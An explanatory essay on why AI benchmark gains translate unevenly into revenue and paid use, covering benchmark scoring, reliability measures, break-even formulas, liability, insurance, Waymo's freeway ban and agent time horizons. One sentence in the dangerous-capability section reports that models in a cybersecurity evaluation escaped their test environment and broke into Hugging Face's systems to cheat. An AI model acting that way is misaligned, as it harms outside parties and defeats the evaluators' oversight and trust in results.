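# Why benchmark gains translate unevenly into paid economic use of AI

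## What does a benchmark score measure, and what does a customer pay for?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. During 2025 and 2026, AI systems reached top scores on several benchmarks whose creators had expected them to stay difficult for years. Customers pay billions of dollars for some of the abilities these benchmarks test and almost nothing for others.

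Scores on a mathematics benchmark, success at freelance work and AI company revenue have risen by very different amounts. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). By September 2026 the best score was 97.6%, according to OpenAI's announcement of its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*. Success at freelance work rose far less. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a test built from real freelance projects, and the best system at the time completed 2.5% of them to a client's standard. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for July 2026, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*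 gives 15.8% for the same model. Over the first eight months of 2026, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of GPT and Claude, rose from $30 billion to $105 billion, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

Within a few months of each other, the leading models had nearly saturated a research-level mathematics test, failed about five in six freelance projects, and brought in revenue for their developers at a pace few companies of their size have matched. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call the gap between scores and economic effect a "productivity paradox" and attribute much of it to how people build benchmarks. Designers often set the difficulty relative to earlier AI systems rather than human workers, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a model to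 the test.

### How a benchmark produces a score

FrontierMath is a clear example because its procedure is public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest would take days. The model reasons in writing, can run code, and then submits a short program that returns the answer. The attempt ends if the model reaches its limit of one million tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns zero. The score is the share of problems that earned a point.

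A wrong answer scores zero on this test, no worse than giving no answer, but a customer who acts on a wrong answer may lose much more than one who gets no answer.

The people who run a benchmark also make choices that change the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly ran out. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another seven, so the 2025 and 2026 scores come from somewhat different problem sets. The sets are also small. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives the best early score as 6.3%, which is three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. The later score of 97.6% is 40 of the 41 that remain private today. The corrections cannot explain the rise, because even if all three early solutions were among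 the 31 problems that Epoch left unchanged, the early score on those problems would be only about 10%.

A more serious worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a 2025 report on repeated runs of several models, states that OpenAI held 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. A model could in principle score well because it had trained on the shared problems. But the ability looks real, because such training could not produce a score of 100%, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists that as the top score, achieved by GPT-6.1 Sol, a later OpenAI model, in a run that Epoch itself carried out in late September 2026.

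The meaning of a benchmark percentage depends on the tasks behind it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem for each system to prove or disprove them. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. The same model scored 97.6% on another mathematics benchmark, but solving the two open problems is arguably the greater feat.

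Strength in one subject also doesn't carry over evenly to others. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led the overall index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164. A company that buys AI to write software would have learned little from the math benchmarks.

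### Agents

Most paid work takes more than one step and has no single answer that a program can check. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

In the freelance test, for example, the Center for AI Safety gives the model a complete desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs for tasks such as drawing, video editing and accounting. The model receives a screenshot, clicks or types, receives the next screenshot, and continues for up to 24 hours. Ordinary software, which developers call a scaffold, relays the screenshots to the model and its commands to the computer. Human evaluators then compare the finished product with the one a paid professional delivered for the same brief. An agent's score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget, and a better scaffold can raise it without any change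 to the model.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds on the same kind of task, which is different from whether it can succeed at all. Epoch AI tested the model GPT-5 on hard problems from school mathematics competitions. In one band of difficulty, GPT-5 got somewhat more than two thirds of its attempts right, but it solved every problem at least once when given four tries.

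Two measures separate these things. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on each of ten independent attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, so its pass@10 (the chance that at least one succeeds) is effectively 100%. The chance that all ten succeed is only 0.9^10, or about 35%.

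Which score matters depends on whether the user can catch failures. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can run the system ten times and keep one correct proof, so pass@10 is the relevant score. But a firm whose agent sends ten invoices without review needs all ten to be right.

Real attempts are rarely independent in the way the formulas assume, because some tasks are harder than others. OpenAI reports results on SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what software does without seeing its source code. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts. It actually solved 68.7%, so it failed nearly a third of the tasks every time. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

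This pattern matters to a buyer. If one system succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and another always succeeds on nine kinds of task and never on the tenth, both score 90% on a benchmark that runs each task once. Averaged over the tasks, though, pass^10 is 35% for the first system and 90% for the second. A firm that learns which tenth of the work to keep away from the second system can rely on it completely for the rest, but somebody has to check everything the first system does because it could fail on any task.

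Benchmark tables seldom give enough information to tell these cases apart, although repeated runs sometimes do. Epoch AI's 2025 report describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, with slightly different software around the model. Each run solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, and together they solved eight, for a pass@2 of 17%. Only four problems, or 8%, were solved both times. All three percentages are accurate results for the same model on the same benchmark. When Astra solved the last remaining problem, QbitAI reported that AI had solved "all" of Tier 4. That claim uses an even looser standard, which counts a problem as solved if any model ever got it right in any run.

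### Capability, usefulness, price and revenue

People often slide from "the model can do this" to "the model is worth a great deal" to "the developer will earn a great deal". Four different quantities are in play:

- Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions. Benchmarks measure this.
- Usefulness to a buyer is how much better off the buyer is with the system than with the next best way of getting the work done, after paying for checking and for mistakes.
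- Price is what the buyer hands over.
- Revenue is what all buyers together pay the developer over some period.

AI models can often do things that aren't useful in themselves, such as solving FrontierMath problems. The people who wrote the problems already know the answers, so nobody would pay for a solution. The skill may well be valuable somewhere else, but a developer can't learn where from the score.

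The price of a model's work can be far below its value to the customer. OpenAI charges developers $10 per million tokens that Astra reads and $50 per million that it writes. At those rates, an attempt at a FrontierMath problem that used the whole million-token budget would cost at most $50, for work that might take a specialist days. OpenAI cannot easily charge close to the specialist's fee, because customers can go elsewhere. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Astra scored 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 73.7%, according to OpenAI's own announcement. When three sellers offer nearly the same thing, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, and buyers keep most of the benefit. Economists call the buyers' share the consumer surplus.

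Subscriptions and free use widen the gap further. OpenAI included Astra in its existing subscription allowances, so subscribers moved from a model that scored 83.0% on Tier 4 to one that scored 97.6% without paying more. Someone who uses a free chatbot to draft a letter benefits from it but adds no revenue directly. Revenue can also overstate use, at least for a while, since a firm may pay for hundreds of accounts that its employees hardly open.

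Revenue also depends on how many customers there are and how much they use, both of which can change without any change in the technology. You and Bye expect that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for some time through diffusion, the spread of an existing technology among firms and households. Revenue growth alone is therefore weak evidence that capability has improved.

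The revenue figures that AI companies and journalists quote are usually run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year, such as one month's revenue times twelve. A combined run rate of $105 billion means that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in about $8.75 billion a month. Because they were growing so fast, their actual revenue over the previous twelve months was much lower. The run rate will match the next year's revenue only if sales hold steady.

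The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys access through another firm's cloud platform, Anthropic records the full amount the customer pays, while OpenAI records only the share the platform passes on. If a customer spent $100 and the platform kept a hypothetical $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI $80. This difference inflates Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's, though it could not by itself produce a tripling in eight months.

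### Dangerous capability, and why anyone would look to the market for a sign of it

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable large-scale harm, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks, helping with biological weapons, or automating AI research without human control. An impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno proposes that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. On this view, the same model can be dangerous when a well-equipped laboratory uses it and nearly harmless when a novice without materials does.

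Developers and governments test for such abilities, but the tests have limits. Results vary with the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and the user's skill, and no safe test can fully reproduce a classified network or an advanced laboratory. Success on a written task may also not carry over to laboratory work. Musheno describes a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A model may also interfere with its own test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information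 that helped them cheat.

Revenue is an appealing signal to use alongside benchmarks because paying customers try a model on their own tasks, which the developer did not choose, and stop paying if it fails. Companies report revenue every few months, and a developer cannot raise it by training a model on leaked test answers. If general ability at difficult work increases both revenue and danger, regulators might be able to use a jump in revenue as a warning of a jump in danger that the benchmarks missed.

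A developer may decline to sell the ability that causes concern. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, and the version that went on sale refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack.

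## How reliable must an AI be before it is worth paying for?

An agent that fails most freelance projects may still save a client money. This depends on what a person would charge, how much it costs to spot the failures, and how much damage the missed ones do. Break-even reliability is the success rate above which using the AI costs less than having a person do the task. It is around 20% for some jobs and above 99% for others.

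### The calculation

Suppose a person does a task for H dollars and, for now, always gets it right. A firm that uses an AI instead faces these costs:

- Running the AI costs a.
- Checking the output costs v, the verification cost. The check catches a wrong output with probability d.
- If the output is right, which happens with probability p, the firm pays nothing more.
- If the output is wrong and the check catches it, a person redoes the task for R.
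- If the output is wrong and the check misses it, the firm loses L. This is the error cost, and it includes repairs, liability and lost trust.

A wrong output therefore costs the firm dR + (1 − d)L on average. Since the AI is wrong with probability 1 − p, the expected cost of using it is

a + v + (1 − p)[dR + (1 − d)L]

The firm breaks even when this equals H. Solving for p gives the break-even reliability, p*:

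p* = 1 − (H − a − v) / [dR + (1 − d)L]

The failure rate a firm can afford is what it saves when the AI gets the task right, divided by the average cost of a failure. If a success saves $44 and a failure costs $440, the firm can afford one failure in ten.

### A cheap mistake and an expensive one

Suppose a person charges $50 to do either of two jobs and another $50 to redo it. Running the AI costs $1, and checking its output costs $5 and catches 90% of wrong outputs. One job is writing a product page for an online shop, where a missed mistake costs $100 in refunds. The other is preparing a tax filing, where a missed mistake costs $10,000 in penalties and professional fees.

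A correct product page or tax filing saves $44. A wrong product page costs 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $100 = $55 on average, so the AI breaks even at a reliability of p* = 1 − 44/55, or 20%. A wrong tax filing costs 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,045 on average, which raises p* to 1 − 44/1,045, or about 96%.

Nearly all of that $1,045 comes from the one wrong filing in ten that the check misses. If the check caught 99% of wrong filings, the average cost of a failure would drop to about $150 and the threshold to about 71%. If the firm did no checking (v = 0 and d = 0), it would need an AI that is right 51% of the time for product pages and 99.5% of the time for tax filings.

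An AI could be worth using even if it fails four times in five. At exactly 20% reliability, the AI gets 20 of every 100 product pages right, a person redoes 72, and eight wrong pages go online. The total cost is $5,000, the same as paying a person to do all 100. But a shop with eight wrong pages in every 100 may lose customers as well as pay refunds. Its loss per wrong page, L, would then be more than $100, and the AI would have to be more than 20% reliable to break even.

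Some firms set a limit on errors rather than putting a price on them. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) models an organisation that automates as much as it can while keeping the error rate among released AI answers below a fixed tolerance. If a check catches 90% of errors and never rejects a right answer, a 1% tolerance requires an AI that is right about 91% of the time, whatever the job. Using the same threshold for every job can be expensive. The firm would keep using people for product pages long after the AI had become cheaper. It would also automate tax filings too early, because at 91% accuracy each filing would cost about $100, twice what a person charges.

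For some work, no success rate is high enough to make the AI worth paying for as long as the firm checks its output. If a + v is greater than H, the top of the fraction is negative and p* is above 100%. Suppose the only way to check a tax filing were to prepare it again for $50. Running and checking the AI would then cost $51, and even a perfect AI would lose the firm a dollar per filing. A better model would help only once it was reliable enough for the firm to skip the check, which for this job means a 99.5% success rate.

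### People make mistakes too

If the person who prepares tax filings gets 2% of them wrong and nobody notices, the true cost of a human filing is $50 + 0.02 × $10,000 = $250. With $250 in place of H, the threshold for a checked AI falls from about 96% to about 77%.

This assumes that people redo rejected filings correctly. If 2% of the redone filings are also wrong, R rises to $250 as well, and the threshold is about 80%.

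| Cost of an uncaught error | AI with no check | AI with a check | AI with a check, if people err 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (product page) | 51% | 20% | 16% |
| $10,000 (tax filing) | 99.5% | 96% | 77% |

If people make uncaught errors at a rate h, the buyer should replace H with H + hL. Human error adds a negligible $2 to the cost of a person's work on the product page, but a substantial $200 on the filing. A firm that has never measured its staff's error rate can't calculate this and will probably leave h at zero.

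### Why use jumps when ability rises smoothly

Suppose an AI fails at both jobs 80% of the time today and its failure rate halves every year. Ignoring human error, the shop can already break even on product pages if it checks them, and it can break even without checking after about eight months. Using the AI for tax filings becomes worthwhile after a little more than four years with checking, and after more than seven without it. Steady improvement therefore changes how the AI is used at four separate times.

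The success rate on tax filings would climb from 60% to 95% between the end of the first year and the end of the fourth. A benchmark made of such filings would show large gains over that period, but a firm that followed the formula would buy nothing. A few months later, the AI would be the cheaper choice for every filing of this kind.

Past break-even, each extra percentage point of reliability saves 55 cents per product page and $10.45 per tax filing. A perfect AI would save $44 on either job. That saving builds up gradually between 20% and 100% reliability for product pages, but for tax filings it all comes in the last four points, where a benchmark has almost no room left to show improvement.

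Adoption in real markets is less abrupt than this. Firms pay different wages and lose different amounts from the same mistake, so they reach their thresholds at different times, and total sales can grow smoothly even if each firm switches all at once. A firm also saves nothing at the threshold itself, so one that must reorganise to use AI will wait for a larger saving. Sales should jump most sharply where many buyers have the same task and similar costs. AI should reach the threshold later on long tasks than on short ones, because agents fail more often as the number of steps grows.

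Simulations support both parts of this argument. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured break-even accuracy in teams of agents that have to anticipate one another. In a task-assignment game, break-even accuracy rose from 65.5% when a wrong action did no extra harm to 77.9% at the highest penalty. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game where the team can survive only a few mistakes, it rose from 62% when the team had five lives to 85% when it had one. For errors that could not trigger the penalty, it stayed at 26% at every penalty level. The penalties are artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to offices, but break-even accuracy changed as the formula predicts.

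Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, found a jump when they studied records of real office work. They asked how many of 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company an agent could handle alone. Their cost formula, much like the one above, combines a low cost for each automatic decision, a higher cost for each decision sent to a person, and a penalty for automatic mistakes. Their agent calls a person when it has too few past examples, when a lot of money is at stake, or when the next step is hard to predict.

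When Pal and Bhattacharya relaxed the limit on unpredictability, the share of individual steps that the agent could take alone rose from 53% to 72%, and the share of cases it could handle from start to finish rose from 7% to 50%. A few common steps, such as recording an invoice, account for most of the difference. In the later cases set aside for testing, these steps made up only 13% of decisions, but 69% of cases included at least one of them. As long as a person had to handle those steps, very few cases could run unattended.

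This jump came from a looser rule, and the agent did not improve. The agent is a simple statistical program, not a language model, and a step counts as "right" if it matches what the company's staff did next. Under the looser rule, the agent completed only 16% of the test cases without human help or any departure from the record.

The same experiment shows that a firm's choice of rule should depend on the cost of an error. The looser rule cut human interventions from 3.02 to 2.26 per case, but the share of cases completed safely fell from 55.6% to 49.6%. If each intervention costs $5 more than an automatic step, the looser rule saves $3.80 per case, but six more cases in every hundred are not completed safely. The looser rule therefore saves money overall only if each of those failures costs less than about $63.

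### Who pays for a mistake

The formula uses a single loss, L, but employees, firms, customers and insurers can each bear a different part of it, so each has a different break-even point.

An employee who uses AI at work gets most of the saved effort and may bear little of the damage. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives an example in which the worker gets a task right 75% of the time, the AI gets it right 65% of the time at almost no cost, and an error hurts the employer much more than the worker. The worker can gain by handing the task to the AI even when the employer loses. In the tax example, a wrong filing might cost the firm $10,000 but earn the employee only a reprimand, which the employee would pay $100 to avoid. If the other costs are the same for both, the employee breaks even when the AI is right 20% of the time, while the firm needs it to be right 96% of the time.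 Between those figures, the employee gains from using the AI at the firm's expense, so the firm has a reason to forbid it.

Customers bear the loss when a firm can disown what its AI tells them. Air Canada tried to do this after its website chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about bereavement fares. According to GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises*, the chatbot said passengers could apply for the discount after flying, but the airline required them to apply beforehand. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal held that a customer cannot be expected to check one part of a company's website against another.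 It awarded Moffatt about C$650, plus interest and fees.

Small awards like this may not change a firm's behaviour much. Suppose a human agent answers a customer's question for C$5, a chatbot answers it for 10 cents, and nobody checks the chatbot's answers. If every wrong answer cost the airline C$650, the chatbot would need to be right 99.2% of the time to break even with the human agent. If only one misinformed customer in a hundred made a claim, the average error would cost the airline C$6.50, and the chatbot would need to be right only 25% of the time. The other 99 customers would bear their own losses. A firm that expects few claims can therefore profit from a chatbot that does its customers more harm than good, unless it loses too much business when they leave.

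Developers have had more success than Air Canada in avoiding liability for false output. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false accusation of embezzlement in ChatGPT's output, partly because OpenAI had warned users that answers could be wrong. The two cases involve different claims under different countries' laws, so they don't establish a general rule. But if other courts follow them, the firm that puts a model in front of customers will bear more of the cost of errors than the firm that built it.

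Professionals can also be personally liable. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and stood by those decisions when challenged. Courts in several countries have since penalised other lawyers for invented citations. Without such penalties, much of the loss from a bad brief would fall on the client and on the court that has to search for the missing cases. A fine moves part of L onto the person who decides whether to check the citations, and looking one up takes little effort.

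### Insurance

A firm can also pay an insurer to take on the loss. If a policy covers all but the first $1,000 of a $10,000 mistake, the firm's L is $1,000, and the threshold for checked tax filings falls from 96% to about 70%. But a well-priced premium would rise to reflect the AI's errors, so the firm would still pay for them.

Until recently, many insurers charged nothing extra to cover losses from AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary business policies covered these losses because they did not exclude them, an arrangement coverage lawyers call "silent AI". The insurers had never priced this risk, so in effect they subsidised firms that used unreliable AI.

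That subsidy has begun to shrink. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most general liability policies in the US, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation). A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury, and another applies to finished products and completed work. Insurers have been asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses. In July 2026 a lawyer who works on coverage disputes told Jergler that nobody would know how many insurers had adopted them until policies came up for renewal.

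The clauses could apply widely because ISO's definition of generative AI covers any machine-based model that learns from data and can create text, images, audio, video or code. Many disputes will be about whether an injury "arose out of" such a model when, for example, an engineer used one to draft part of a design. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers now explicitly include AI cover in their policies instead, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

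An insurance exclusion raises the reliability a buyer needs from an AI, even though the AI itself has not changed. Uncertainty about cover has a similar effect, because a cautious firm will plan for the possibility that its insurer refuses to pay.

### Waymo and the California freeways

Driverless taxis need far higher reliability than any office task discussed so far, because a single error can kill someone. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has published an analysis of the 271 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. These rates correspond to per-mile success rates of 99.99993% for Waymo and 99.99962% for human drivers.

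An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, supports the general finding. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examines about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes and varies by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

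Even so, on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

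The 82% figure has little bearing on this decision because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. An average can also hide situations in which a system repeatedly fails. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrections, but the cars kept entering construction zones afterward. It therefore makes sense that California treated freeways and city streets as separate tasks. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

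Waymo also continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it could not support a taxi business. Here a + v exceeds H, because the company would have to pay for a specialist in each car as well as the sensors and software, so a robotaxi would cost more to run than an ordinary taxi, however well it drives.

### Is it rational to demand more of machines than of people?

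Many people hold machines to a higher standard. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that people expect robots to be better than humans and that driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that data from millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video".

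Part of the higher standard for AI is a mistake. A firm that forgets to count its own staff's 2% error rate will insist on an AI that prepares tax filings correctly 96% of the time, when 77% would be enough. If it rejects an AI that is right 90% of the time, it pays $250 per filing, including the cost of human errors, instead of about $110. On city streets, the same mistake would lead to injuries. By Waymo's own figures, there would be about three more injury crashes for every million miles shifted from its cars back to human drivers.

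But a buyer can have good reasons to ask for more. One is that copies of the same software tend to fail together. Suppose a firm prepares 1,000 tax filings a year and loses $10,000 on each one that is wrong. If its staff make independent mistakes on 2% of filings, about 20 will be wrong and the firm will lose about $200,000, with little variation from year to year. An AI with a 2% chance each year of a fault that spoils every filing has the same average loss. But on average once in fifty years it would cost the firm $10 million, which might bankrupt it.

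Insurers worry that a single AI fault can repeat many times. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective run and turn one bad unit into thousands of identical claims. Waymo's freeway fault likewise affected its whole fleet, and the company had to recall all 4,488 cars, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Three human drivers among thousands making this mistake in a construction zone would be unremarkable, but Waymo's cars all have, in effect, the same driver, so any of them could make it.

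One update can correct every copy of shared software, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a known fault will be fixed soon. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls. Waymo had finished updating its cars to respond better to police directing traffic by hand, but it was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes. Federal investigators are also looking into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and most of those violations came after an update meant to prevent them.

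Another good reason is that buyers don't know p. If a firm tests an AI on 50 tax filings and finds no errors, it can't be confident that the AI is above the 96% threshold, because a system that is right only 94% of the time would pass such a test about once in twenty tries. The firm would need about 600 filings without an error to rule out anything below 99.5% with the same confidence. Developers also keep changing their systems. Reimer points out that Waymo's present software may differ from the versions that drove many of the recorded miles. An online shop can test an AI well enough on product pages in an afternoon, but a firm whose errors are expensive needs either a long trial or a wide margin of safety.

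A buyer may also have to pay for an AI's mistakes but not for a person's. If an outside accountant makes a $10,000 error, the accountant or the accountant's insurer may cover it. If the AI's developer accepts no such liability and the firm's own insurer excludes AI, the firm pays the full amount. The firm should then compare the AI with a person who costs $50 rather than $250, which raises its threshold to 96%. The right threshold for society is still 77%, because somebody pays for the accountant's mistakes too. An AI with reliability between 77% and 96% would reduce total losses, but the firm would be right to turn it down until the developer or an insurer agreed to share the risk.

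## Why do AI agents become less reliable on longer tasks?

The break-even calculation uses a single success rate for each job, but that rate usually falls as the job gets longer. The simplest explanation is that a longer job has more steps, and the agent can go wrong at each one. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it can't undo them. It completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100). Doubling the length squares the success rate, so it completes a 200-step task only 13% of the time. To complete the 100-step task 90% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

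### Recovery and its limits

Agents complete more long tasks when they can recover from errors. A coding agent that runs its program and sees it crash can try to fix the fault. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Retries also help when a test shows that a step has failed. With two independent tries at every step, both fail once in 10,000 steps, and the agent finishes 99% of its 100-step tasks.

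Easy steps improve an agent's reliability less than one might expect. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and 90 of them, such as opening files, never fail. If the agent succeeds at each of the other ten 99% of the time, it finishes 90% of its tasks. But if 99% is the average success rate over all 100 steps, the agent must fail each of the ten hard steps 10% of the time, and it finishes only 35% of its tasks.

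How errors are spread across tasks matters more. An agent that makes no errors on nine tasks in ten, but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the other one, also averages a 1% error rate per step, yet it finishes 90% of its 100-step tasks.

Some features of long tasks make the compounding worse. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) points out that an agent's false belief about the state of the work can affect its later decisions, so one error leads to others. An agent may also use up something it can't replace, lose access to an action it needs later, or stop early because it mistakes a half-finished job for a finished one. Unlike a crash, a refund to the wrong customer may produce no error message, and the firm may never get the money back.

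Developers can build retries, progress records and checks into the scaffold, but a more elaborate scaffold doesn't always produce better results. Salman and colleagues gave the same 100 tasks to two agent systems, OpenClaw and the simpler NanoBot. OpenClaw completed 31% and NanoBot 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a smaller set of tasks that were measured more closely, both completed 26%, and OpenClaw typically took about three times as long. The records for the main test don't include full model settings, so the scaffolds may not be the only difference between the two systems.

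### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The number of steps is a poor basis for comparing tasks because one agent may need ten commands where another needs a hundred. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability. METR expects an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent itself usually works several times faster than the expert.

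METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks and tests agents on them. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses estimates or times from its quality checks. It then runs each agent about six times on each task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

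Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. For a task of length t, the curve gives the success rate as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β (beta) determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that best fit each agent's results. Solving for t gives the length of task that the agent completes with probability p:

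p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 10 hours and β is 0.8. For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising that to the power 1/0.8 gives about 0.18, so the 80% horizon is about 1.8 hours. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes.

A β of about 0.8 is realistic, since METR's August 2025 results for GPT-5 imply that value. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports time horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%.

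### Ord's half-life model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve, which follows directly from the compounding argument. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with h as the half-life. The agent completes half of all tasks of length h, a quarter of those twice as long, and an eighth of those three times as long. The formula is

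p-horizon = h × log2(1/p)

With the same 10-hour horizon at 50%, the two models give very different answers at higher success rates:

| Success rate required | METR's curve (β = 0.8) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 1.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 38 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |

Ord's model predicts higher success rates than METR's curve on short tasks and lower rates on long ones. For a 30-hour task, it predicts 12.5%, while METR's curve predicts 29%.

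Figures from real work suggest that AI agents finish long tasks more often than they would if their failure rate stayed constant throughout a task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. In October 2026, they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so the agents would have finished only 21% of the longer tasks. In March, they finished 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with the 5% expected under a constant failure rate.

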